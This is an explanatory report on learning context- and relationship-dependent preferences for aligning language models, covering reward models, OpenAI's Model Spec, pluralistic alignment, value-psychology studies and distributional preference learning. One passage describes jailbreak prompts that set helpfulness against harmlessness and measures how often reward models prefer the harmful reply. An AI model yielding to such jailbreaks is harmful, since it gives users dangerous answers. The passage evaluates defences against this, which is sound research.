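# Learning preferences that depend on context and relationship, instead of one fixed set of values, for AI alignment

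## Fixed value sets, and preferences that depend on context and relationship

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with what people value. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of that effort comes late in training. A developer first trains the model to predict text from a large collection of documents, then trains it again so that its replies suit the people who will read them. Developers need a standard for judging replies in the second round, and they usually use either a scoring function learned from people's choices or a written list of principles. Either one is a fixed value set if it applies unchanged to all users and situations, as it usually does.

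People's preferences vary more than that. A nurse and a patient want different answers to the same medical question, and the patient may want one answer when just curious and another when deciding on surgery. Several research groups have therefore tried to learn preferences together with their context, meaning any fact about the situation, the task or the people involved that can change which response someone prefers.

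### A learned score

The target is learned from comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests a polite apology with a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The person prefers the polite reply, and the record contains the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one.

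From many such records the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score. In the usual construction, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the developer takes a language model and alters its last layer so that it puts out a single number instead of text. The Bradley-Terry model then links the numbers to the choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

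Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two replies, and r is the score. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%.

Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic formula by assuming that a person perceives each reply's true score plus a random error, and picks whichever reply seems to score higher. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ). Because the predicted choices depend only on differences between scores, adding five points to every reply to a given prompt changes none of them, so the recorded choices can't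 be used to determine a reply's absolute score.

In the last step the developer trains the language model to write replies that score well. This step uses reinforcement learning: the model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. Many methods add a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. With the penalty that Zeng and colleagues write down, the best achievable model gives each reply with a probability proportional to

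π₀(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets how heavily drift counts against it.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of the people making comparisons prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the direct answer a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes β = 0.1 as a common default in direct preference optimization, a related method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With that β, if the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the fully trained one gives the direct answer about 98% of the time to every user, including the 40% who wanted the caveats.

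Gârbacea objects that this serves a hypothetical "average user" who may match no real person, and that an averaged reward cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. The second claim seems too strong on the formula alone, since agreement pushes the gap up and an even split pushes it to zero. But the gap does not show whether people disagree with one another or are each unsure. A gap of 0.41 fits both a population of people with firm, conflicting preferences and one where each person chooses the direct answer six times in ten. The first population needs two kinds of answer, while people in the second may be content with either.

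A single reward function can still use context in the prompt, x, because its score depends on x. If the student's prompt had mentioned a friend instead of a professor, people might have ranked the two replies differently, and the reward model could have learned the difference. The problem is context missing from the prompt. Standard comparison data don't include who made the choice, and they include the situation and the relationship only if the user mentioned them. Context that influenced a recorded choice but is missing from the training data is called hidden context.

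### A written list of values

The other common target is a document. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, and on October 29, 2026 it reorganised that document around five values. The announcement, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives as the reason that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what each value covers:

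- Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundation: understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimization: keeping within firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- Honesty and transparency: being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- Human agency: strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
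- Care: attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on.

The chain of command, a ranking of instructions, turns these values into something closer to a procedure. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how it works. A small set of hard rules binds everyone, and no instruction can override them, so the model should refuse a user who asks for help with a bomb. People can change a larger set of defaults by asking. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default against abuse. Defaults about tone can change on a hint, while defaults about truthfulness and objectivity change only when someone asks explicitly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and concluded that the October revision left this hierarchy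 fundamentally unchanged.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them against it, but the Spec does not prescribe a training method, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect it. A developer can use both a written list and a learned score, since training a model on written principles may still require judgments from people or another model.

A list like this fixes the values and leaves the behaviour some room to vary. One new subsection concerns context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference, and a user who once mentioned her pregnancy to the model should not find it revealed in a draft to her colleagues. Such rules give some support to the argument that written values, read with judgement, are already sensitive to context. But the list gives little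 guidance on how to weigh one value against another for a particular person. Mowshowitz notes that the five values frequently conflict. OpenAI wrote in March that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context, and that intelligence alone does not settle the trade-offs. Settling them also takes judgement, and under a single document that judgement is largely OpenAI's, applied by the model to a user it may know almost nothing about.

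### What a single target can miss

Suppose a manager asks two employees, Ruth and Karim, to give up Saturday to help move the office. Both want to refuse, and each asks a language model to draft the message. The following week, Ruth's mother, who is moving flat, asks Ruth for a Saturday, and Karim's mother asks the same of Karim. Both ask the model to help them refuse again.

The model can write a short refusal with no reasons, or a longer one that explains and apologises. Ruth wants the short one for the manager, because she thinks reasons invite a manager to argue, and the long one for her mother, who she thinks would take a bare "no" as a slight. Karim wants to give the manager an explanation, because the manager writes his appraisal, and to send his mother two blunt lines, because anything longer would alarm her.

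Three comparisons pull apart three kinds of variation.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Kind of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth refusing the manager, and Karim refusing the manager | The manager, the request, the timing | Between people |
| Ruth refusing the manager in an ordinary week, and in the week before her pay review | Ruth, the manager, the request | Within one person, across situations |
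| Ruth refusing the manager, and Ruth refusing her mother | Ruth, a free Saturday, help with a move | Within one person, across relationships |

The comparisons are reliable only to the extent that the tasks in the middle column match. If the manager had asked for a report and the mother for a visit, a change in Ruth's wording could come from the task as easily as from the relationship. Comparing Ruth's message to her mother with Karim's message to his is even less clear, because some of the difference may come from Ruth and Karim and some from what each mother is like.

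Much of the case against a single target concerns differences between people, and some of it concerns differences between situations. In Gârbacea's examples, one user wants formal notation where another wants analogies, and the same user wants different things under time pressure than at leisure. Imai and colleagues also separate the two, treating age, gender and education as differences among the people who choose, and the framing of the conversation as a difference in context. Relationships are easier to overlook. Gârbacea's account of what preferences encode covers task, expertise, personal values, culture and passing circumstances such as urgency and stress, but doesn't separately list who the other party is.

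There are two reasons to treat a relationship separately from the rest of the situation, even though it is also a fact about the circumstances. First, it can outlast any one situation. Ruth's pay review will be over in a week, but her mother will be her mother in every situation she asks about. Second, a relationship involves another person, with a history and expectations that Ruth knows well but seldom types into a prompt. A relational preference is one that depends on who the parties are to each other, such as parent and child or manager and employee. Some writers use "relational" for a stronger claim, that obligations arise from relationships and are not preferences at all.

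The choices of Ruth and Karim also show why correcting for one kind of variation may not be enough. Suppose a developer fits a reward model that takes in the recipient but not the person asking. For messages to the manager, the data contain one choice of the short refusal, from Ruth, and one of the long refusal, from Karim, so the fitted gap between the two refusals is zero. The same happens for messages to a mother. If the developer instead fits a separate reward model for each person and leaves out the recipient, each person's record contains one short choice and one long one, so both gaps are again zero. Ruth and Karim each have definite preferences that neither kind of reward model can represent, because the score has to depend on the person and the relationship together. The example is contrived, and real people will rarely be such exact opposites, but the same problem will appear in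 a weaker form in any population where people differ in how much a relationship matters to them.

Wanting something different from one message to the next doesn't necessarily mean that Ruth has changed her mind, either. If she once told the model that she likes short messages, that can still be true even if it doesn't apply to the message to her mother. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember their users, builds on this distinction between whether a preference is still valid and whether it applies in a given situation.

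### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

When people disagree, a developer has to decide how the model should respond. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three possible answers, and later work has largely kept its terms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep car access as it is.

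Under Overton pluralism, the model's reply presents all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The shares do not matter here, so the reply includes the 20% position alongside the others. Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

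Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies. If it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it answers the question about the streets from that priority and stays consistent with it. It is not enough for the reply to change with the instruction, because the change could rest on a stereotype of the group in question. The developer must also decide which perspectives to allow.

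Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population does. Put the question to it a thousand times and about 500 replies favour broad expansion, 300 favour exemptions and 200 favour the present arrangement. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where M stands for the model, H for the humans, and g for the group whose answers serve as the reference. The condition has no content until someone names g. It also carries over whatever the group believes, so a harmful opinion that 10% of people hold should turn up in 10% of the replies unless the developer screens it out.

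These definitions deal mainly with variation between people, so Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization, fitting a reply to one individual, as a related problem and warn that success at either does not imply success at the other. A model could reproduce exactly how often people explain themselves when refusing their mothers and still give Ruth the two blunt lines that Karim wanted. Steerable pluralism comes closest to her case, since the perspective to follow can be a role such as "a daughter writing to her mother". But it requires someone to state the role and to know how Ruth in particular would write to her mother.

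## Whether people's value priorities change with the situation and the relationship

Ruth and Karim are fictional, and the case for learning preferences in context depends on real people resembling them. If people ranked their values the same way in every situation and relationship, a developer could give each user a questionnaire once and apply the result everywhere. Two studies from autumn 2026 bear on whether they do. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares people's answers to a general questionnaire with the values they ranked for particular questions. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compares how the same person comes across in messages to different friends, relatives and colleagues.

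### Schwartz's ten basic values

Both studies describe people in terms of ten values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

| Value | What it gives weight to |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| Hedonism | One's own pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
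| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others or break social rules |
| Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, in the order of the table, so that universalism sits next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive, while opposite values conflict, as stimulation does with conformity. In the standard questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of different people, each a sentence or two long, and say how much they resemble each person. Their answers give one profile, with a score for every value, meant to describe them in general.

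Schwartz's theory allows people to act on different values over the course of a day. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, distinguish value traits, which are lasting dispositions, from value states, which are what matters to someone during a particular activity. They prompted 374 people in Poland seven times a day for a week to report what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been. Among the strongest links that participants reported, watching television was associated mostly with hedonism (49%), studying for school with achievement (43%) and travelling by vehicle with personal security (44%).

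People unsurprisingly think about danger on the bus and fun on the sofa. A developer needs to know whether a person's general value profile still predicts which value they will put first when several are at stake.

### A general profile as a guide to particular questions

Yao and colleagues built a dataset, Re³Culture, that can be used to test whether people's value priorities change with the situation. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore (their detailed tables count 924). Each participant filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire and then answered about a dozen concrete questions, for a total of 6,402 records. For each question, participants picked the relevant values from a short list, ranked them, and wrote an answer to match the ranking.

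Participants ranked the values twice, once for themselves and once according to what they thought their community expected. When asked whether a person should avoid the spotlight, one Singaporean ranked modesty first for the community but rewarding competence first for themselves. We can't tell from the data how often the two rankings normally agree, because reviewers returned the work of anyone whose two sets of answers looked alike on more than 80% of questions.

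To compare the rankings with the questionnaire, the researchers had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, assign each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten. Suppose someone ranks "respecting people's choices about their own life" above "respecting and following social norms", and the model assigns these to self-direction and conformity. The questionnaire predicts this pair correctly if that person also scored higher on self-direction than on conformity. Across all such pairs, its accuracy was about 0.53, where guessing would get 0.50. Other people's questionnaires predicted a participant's rankings less accurately the less they resembled the participant's own, so a profile carries some information about the person, but very little.

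The average ranking also changed with the topic. On law, rights and social justice, participants gave 20.1% of the weight to conformity and 15.3% to self-direction. On personal life choices, they gave 11.5% to conformity and 36.1% to self-direction, so any fixed order for these two values would be wrong on one of the topics.

The figure of 0.53 probably understates how well a general profile can predict which values people pick. The questionnaire has 21 items for ten values, about two per value, and short scales are noisy. Even with a longer, revised questionnaire, Skimina and colleagues found that answers to items about the same value sometimes agreed poorly. Consistency, where 1 is perfect, was 0.52 for personal security and 0.86 for protecting nature. GPT-5.4 will have misclassified some values too. Both kinds of error pull the accuracy towards 0.50. The scoring also compares only a participant's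 top-ranked value with the others that the participant picked, so correctly predicting that someone with a low tradition score will never pick tradition does not raise the accuracy.

A bigger gap is that participants never ranked the same question twice, so nobody knows how well a person's ranking would match their ranking of the same question a week later. If the two agreed only 60% of the time, 0.53 would be fairly high, but if they agreed 95% of the time, it would be very low and the situation would have to explain most of the change in rankings.

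The reversal between topics could partly reflect the study's design. The short list of values differed from question to question, and the researchers compiled it from the values language models cited when answering by default or while playing members of various cultures. Participants could add values, but a list with more conformity items will tend to get more conformity votes. Participants also chose their topics, so the people who answered about law were not exactly the same people who answered about life choices. The averages are what we would expect if individuals reorder their values from topic to topic, but they don't show whether any individual does.

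The researchers kept only questions that participants rated as culturally distinctive and that models had answered differently when playing people from different cultures. So people's priorities may shift less in ordinary requests to a chatbot.

### Differences inside a culture, and simulated people

Yao and colleagues measured the average gap between pairs of groups across Schwartz's ten values, on a questionnaire scale from 0 to 5. The gap averaged 0.354 between the four cultures and 0.306 between subgroups of the same culture, defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity. They write that subgroup differences "approach or exceed" those between cultures, though on these two figures they only approach them. Small subgroups also have noisier averages than whole national samples, which inflates the 0.306 somewhat. Even so, setting a model's values by country would ignore differences within each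 country that are nearly as large as those between countries. These figures come from the general questionnaire, so they measure variation between people and don't show whether a person's values change from one situation to the next.

Recruiting enough people from every subgroup is expensive, so some developers use a language model to simulate their answers instead. The researchers tested this with general-purpose models, models built for particular regions, and models they had fine-tuned on cultural data. Telling a model to answer as a member of a culture, or as a person of a given age, gender and background, brought its questionnaire answers closer to the real ones, but random subsets of real participants were a closer match than the simulations. Within each culture, the simulated subgroups also differed less from one another than the real subgroups did. The simulated answers were closer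 to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and in nearly every culture they were closer to what participants believed their community valued than to what participants valued themselves.

Some of the compression may come from the set-up. For the demographic simulations, the researchers used a setting that makes a model's output less random and took one answer per profile, while real subgroups differ partly by chance. These choices don't obviously explain the tilt towards younger adults and visible norms. Because of the compression, a developer who tests a pluralistic model on simulated people risks underestimating how much real people disagree.

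### What a choice reveals about values

Reward models learn from people's choices between replies, and a method can infer people's values from those choices only if values influenced them. Yao and colleagues examined this using PRISM, a public dataset in which users rated AI replies and commented on them. They took 775 conversations from 200 users, all about values or controversial subjects, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the reasons users gave for their preferences. Users mentioned values in 11.4% of the comments, helpfulness in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%, and many comments gave several reasons.

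The researchers divided the pairs of replies into quarters by how far apart the two replies were in the values they expressed. People mentioned values in 5.7% of comments in the closest quarter, 15.5% in the second, 13.9% in the third and 10.4% in the furthest, although one would expect more mentions when the replies expressed very different values.

This is a problem for inference because a recorded choice adds all the reasons together. Suppose a reply's score is r = q + v, where q is its general quality and v is its fit with the person's values. The choice between two replies depends only on

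r₁ − r₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (v₁ − v₂)

and the data can't show how much came from each bracket. Ruth may pick the short refusal because she wants to guard her independence, or because the long one got the date of the office move wrong, and the two explanations predict different choices next time. More comparisons help only if quality and values vary separately across the pairs. If the better-written replies also happen to lean towards self-direction, the reward model will learn that Ruth prizes self-direction. Adding context makes matters harder: when her choices switch between her manager and her mother, the cause could be that one pair of drafts contained a clumsy one.

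A developer who only wants to produce replies that people like can ignore much of this, since helpfulness is a good reason to prefer a reply. But knowing why people chose as they did helps when the developer wants to apply what the model learned to a new situation. The 11.4% may also understate the influence of values, because it counts only people who mentioned them, and GPT-5.4 had instructions to ignore unstated reasons. Someone who calls a reply helpful, for example, may partly mean that it took their side.

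Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask people directly about their priorities, because people with different priorities can reach the same conclusion. When two of their Singaporean participants considered whether neighbours should press residents to set the air-conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave, both said it should stay a personal choice. One had ranked educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second, while the other had ranked people's freedom to choose how they live first. They might disagree if there were a real electricity shortage.

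Asking people outright also has a weakness, because the order of their values is often hard to see in their answers. A language model judged 95.3% of the written answers consistent with the values their writers had ranked, but found that only 34.9% clearly reflected the order. When the researchers swapped the top two values, these figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%, so the order does carry information. Reviewers had already sent back answers that didn't match the ranking, which makes the 95.3% less impressive.

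### A separate profile for each relationship

Whereas Re³Culture varies the question, Koo and colleagues studied the same person across different relationships. Eighteen people each uploaded three to seven chat logs from WhatsApp, Discord, Slack and iMessage, for a total of 79. The system splits each log into conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. Gemma 3 27B, a language model that the researchers hosted themselves to keep the chats private, then rates the participant in each conversation from 1 to 5 on each of Schwartz's ten values, or enters "no data". The profile for each relationship is a weighted average of these ratings, with more weight given to conversations that Gemma rates as more revealing.

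The study's two odds ratios measure different things. The ratio of 2.00 shows how well the ratings identify a relationship. The researchers set aside 30% of each participant's conversations, averaged the remaining ratings for each relationship, and assigned each held-out conversation to the relationship with the most similar average. They got 36.8% right, against 23.0% by chance, so most assignments were still wrong. In odds, that is 0.368/0.632 = 0.58 against 0.230/0.770 = 0.30, a ratio of about 1.95. A statistical model that accounts for the number of relationships each person uploaded gives 2.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.48. Accuracy was above the participant's own chance level for 16 of the 18 participants.

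This matching can succeed even when the value ratings are wrong. Gemma took a joke between one participant and his mother literally and gave him a low score for universalism. Another log contained threatening religious language that came from silly photographs and a running joke about *The Exorcist*. If a group of friends joked like this all the time, their profile would be distinctive but wrong, and their held-out conversations would still match it very well.

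The ratio of 1.78 gives some protection against that, because it brings in the participants' own view. Before seeing any results, they rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward this person than toward that one", on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers set these 174 answers against the difference that the system had inferred:

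d = (mean rating with X − mean rating with Y) / pooled standard deviation

Each one-unit rise in d multiplied the odds of stronger agreement by 1.78 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.23). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing at one value of d would have about a 64% chance one unit higher. When neutral answers were excluded, participants and the system agreed on the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time. But the statements covered only the largest statistically significant differences for each participant, so agreement on a typical difference could well be lower. The researchers avoided small differences because they doubted that people can judge them.

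Neither ratio can separate the effect of the relationship from that of the subject of conversation. One participant scored high on achievement in a Discord group about speedrunning, or finishing video games as fast as possible. He attributed the score to what the group talked about, and he would presumably have agreed that he shows more achievement there than elsewhere. A clearer case came from a participant who had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. His messages showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, which he attributed to having to direct people. The type of task and the kind of people were roughly the same, but his role differed. This is one man's account of two projects, but it is the study's closest parallel to Ruth refusing two people the same favour.

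Ten categories are also few for tracking how priorities change. One participant compared her security scores in two work relationships and found that they reflected her cautious way of asking permission in one and her worries about data privacy in the other. Yao and colleagues similarly complain that self-direction can cover creativity, freedom of choice and privacy. They gave participants options from a list of 396 narrower values, then grouped the answers into Schwartz's ten to compare them with the questionnaire. Broad categories can hide a real change in priorities or make two unrelated concerns look like a change in one value.

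Koo and colleagues offer as evidence for the ratings that they reproduce Schwartz's circle. Neighbouring values tended to rise together (average correlation 0.26), and opposite values tended to move in opposite directions (−0.17). But the prompt told Gemma that it specialised in Schwartz's theory, so the pattern could come from the model's prior knowledge of the theory. When 12 models rated four of the researchers' own chat logs, they ranked the ten values in similar orders (average rank correlation 0.81). Models can make the same mistake, though, and for privacy reasons no human raters checked the participants' chats.

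The 18 participants had a median age of 19.5, and all had a university education or were getting one. Such a sample can show that some people come across differently in different relationships, but not how common or how large the differences are in general.

### Whether a changed expression is a changed preference

Koo and colleagues profiled the values that a person expresses in a relationship, and they do not claim to have measured changes in what people value. One participant remarked that he cares about achievement far more than his chats suggest. This fits well with the distinction between traits and states. Ruth could value her independence and her family equally all year, even if her manager's request brings out one and her mother's request brings out the other.

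On that reading, her values never change, but she still wants different drafts for the two recipients. A writing assistant may only need to learn how her choice depends on the recipient, because its job is to predict which draft she would pick. An assistant that advises her or acts for her has a harder job, because if it serves whichever value the relationship brings out, it may neglect another that she holds just as strongly.

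People's behaviour also reflects what they feel free to do. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* analysed 13,873 everyday acts reported by 374 people. It found that the importance people gave to different values followed Schwartz's circular model of values when they had chosen the act, but not when someone else or the circumstances had imposed it. An employee's message to the manager who writes their appraisal probably falls between chosen and imposed, and is weaker evidence of what the employee values than a message to a friend.

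A direct test would have the same people choose between AI-written drafts of the same message to different recipients, then choose again some weeks later. Neither 2026 study did this. Past messages would not be a safe substitute for these choices, because people do not always endorse their own habits. One of the 18 participants noticed how often she apologised when writing to her parents and said she might check for it next time, but an assistant trained on her old messages would have learned the habit.

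## Reward models that learn or are told the missing context

If Ruth picks the long refusal for her mother but her prompt doesn't mention her mother, the recipient is hidden context, and the reward model must still give each refusal a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how such scores rank the replies, and many later attempts to restore the missing context build on their result.

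They define hidden context broadly, to include who made the choice, the date, the instructions the annotator was following, and lapses of attention. The math is the same for all of these, so the result applies equally to differences between people and to differences within one person across situations or relationships.

### Reward training as a Borda count

Take three replies, a, b and c. In 60% of cases the person choosing ranks a over b over c, and in the other 40% the ranking is b over c over a. The cases could be different people, or they could all be Ruth, writing to colleagues 60% of the time and to family 40%. If the dataset compares every pair equally often, each reply wins these shares of its comparisons:

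| Reply | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The total is equivalent to the reply's Borda count, named after a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average position on the ballots. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, so reply b gets the highest score even though a beats b 60% of the time.

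The proof looks at the point where training can't improve the fit any further. There, for every reply i,

Σ σ( r(i) − r(j) ) = Σ p(i, j)

where both sums run over all the other replies j, and p(i, j) is the share of comparisons that i really wins against j. The left side is the total that the reward model predicts for i, and the right side is the actual total. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must come out in the same order as the actual totals.

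In the example, setting a's score to zero and solving the equations gives b a score of about 0.31 and c a score of about −1.24. The fitted model then predicts that b beats a 58% of the time, but the real figure is 40%. One number per reply cannot reproduce all three win rates, and b scores higher than a because it always beats c. If the developer drops c from the data, a leads b by 0.41, so which of the two scores higher depends on whether the data includes c, a reply that nobody ranks first.

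Reply b may be the right winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda counts favour consensus candidates, and b is one because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank a last. The 40% also rank c above a, which is some evidence that they strongly dislike a. But the evidence is weak, because the gap in Borda score between two replies grows with the number of replies ranked between them, which depends on what the language model happened to generate. A compromise also makes sense only when one reply has to serve everyone. If the 60% are Ruth's colleagues and the 40% are her family, the model can give her a for her colleagues and b for her family, as long as it knows who she is writing to.

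Strength of feeling matters more in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% have high incomes and each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each low-income student gains ten. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

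A comparison records which reply someone preferred, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the ranking of replies by average benefit. Ordinary training does recover that ranking when hidden context adds the same pattern of noise to every reply. This condition is reasonable when the noise comes from careless clicking, but not when it comes from differences between rich and poor students.

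A Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If just over a third of the people who prefer *a* dishonestly ranked *b* last, *b*'s total would fall below 1.2 and *a* would win.

Later theory has qualified the result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that reward training does respect majorities if only one evaluator labels each comparison. It also cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitably reweighting the training loss can enforce majority preferences between pairs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a population-proportional alternative, which is closer to distributional pluralism. These proposals change how training combines the contexts, but they don't give the model the missing context.

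### A distribution of scores for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to stop forcing each reply into one number. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores, meant to show how the reply's value varies with the hidden context. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s and treats the score as normally distributed. The chance that reply 1 beats reply 2 is then

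Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, as before. A second, categorical version spreads probability over a row of evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have two humps if opinion splits in two.

A wide distribution flags a reply whose value depends on something the model can't see. For a whole dataset, the researchers compute

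r² = V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of the mean scores across replies and W is the average variance within a single reply's distribution. A value near 1 means that the visible text explains nearly all the variation, and a low value points to hidden context.

They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Merging the halves without labels makes the instruction each annotator followed a hidden context. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions had a lower r² on the combined data than on either half, but a single r² is hard to interpret, since 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone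 in the other.

Merging the data also causes a practical problem. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and many work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. The researchers collected pairs of replies to such prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
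|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, ranked cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious ranking compares replies by the 1st percentile of their score distributions, which is close to the worst case. It reduced the preference for harmful replies from 25.1% with a single score to 13.4%, but lowered accuracy by two points. The improvement came from the caution, because the distributional models did slightly worse than the single score when they ranked replies by mean. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

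Caution works for jailbreaks because the safe reply is the right one whenever the two objectives clash. It would not help Ruth, because both of her refusals would get wide score distributions and a cautious ranking would favour a bland third reply that offends nobody. The method also treats the scores of two competing replies as independent, so it can learn that people disagree about both refusals, but not that the short one does well exactly when the long one does badly. A developer using it learns that context is missing but still has to find out what that context is.

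### Stating the context

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed making the context explicit. Their procedure first identifies the context, which someone states or the model infers, and then judges the replies given that context. The model's error likewise splits into error in identifying the context and error in judging the replies given that context.

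Let Δ be the true gap between the scores of two replies to a prompt. In context z, which has probability p(z), the gap is Δ_z. Pitis and colleagues take the overall gap to be the average over contexts, Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z. The model has its own estimates, written with hats, and its error is

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) Δ_z − Σ p̂(z) Δ̂_z

Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) Δ̂_z turns the right side into

Σ p(z) [ Δ_z − Δ̂_z ] + Σ Δ̂_z [ p(z) − p̂(z) ]

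The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The sum with p(z) in front is the prediction error, which measures how badly the model predicts preferences when given the context. The other sum is the inference error, which measures how badly the model infers the context, weighted by the model's estimate of how much each context matters.

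With one true context c and one guess ĉ, the bound becomes |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|. Suppose Ruth's true gap between the long and short refusal is +2 when she writes to her mother, and the model would estimate +1.5 for her mother and −1.5 for her manager. If the model guesses that she is writing to her manager when she is writing to her mother, it is off by 3.5, of which 0.5 is prediction error and 3 is inference error. If it instead guesses an aunt for whom it would also estimate +1.5, the wrong guess adds no error.

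The inequality holds however one divides up the contexts, so it doesn't prove that two steps work better than one. It is more useful for showing where the difficulty lies. More detailed contexts make it easier to predict the preference once the context is known, but they also make the context harder to infer. At the extreme, a context could name the preferred reply, and inferring the context would then be the whole problem.

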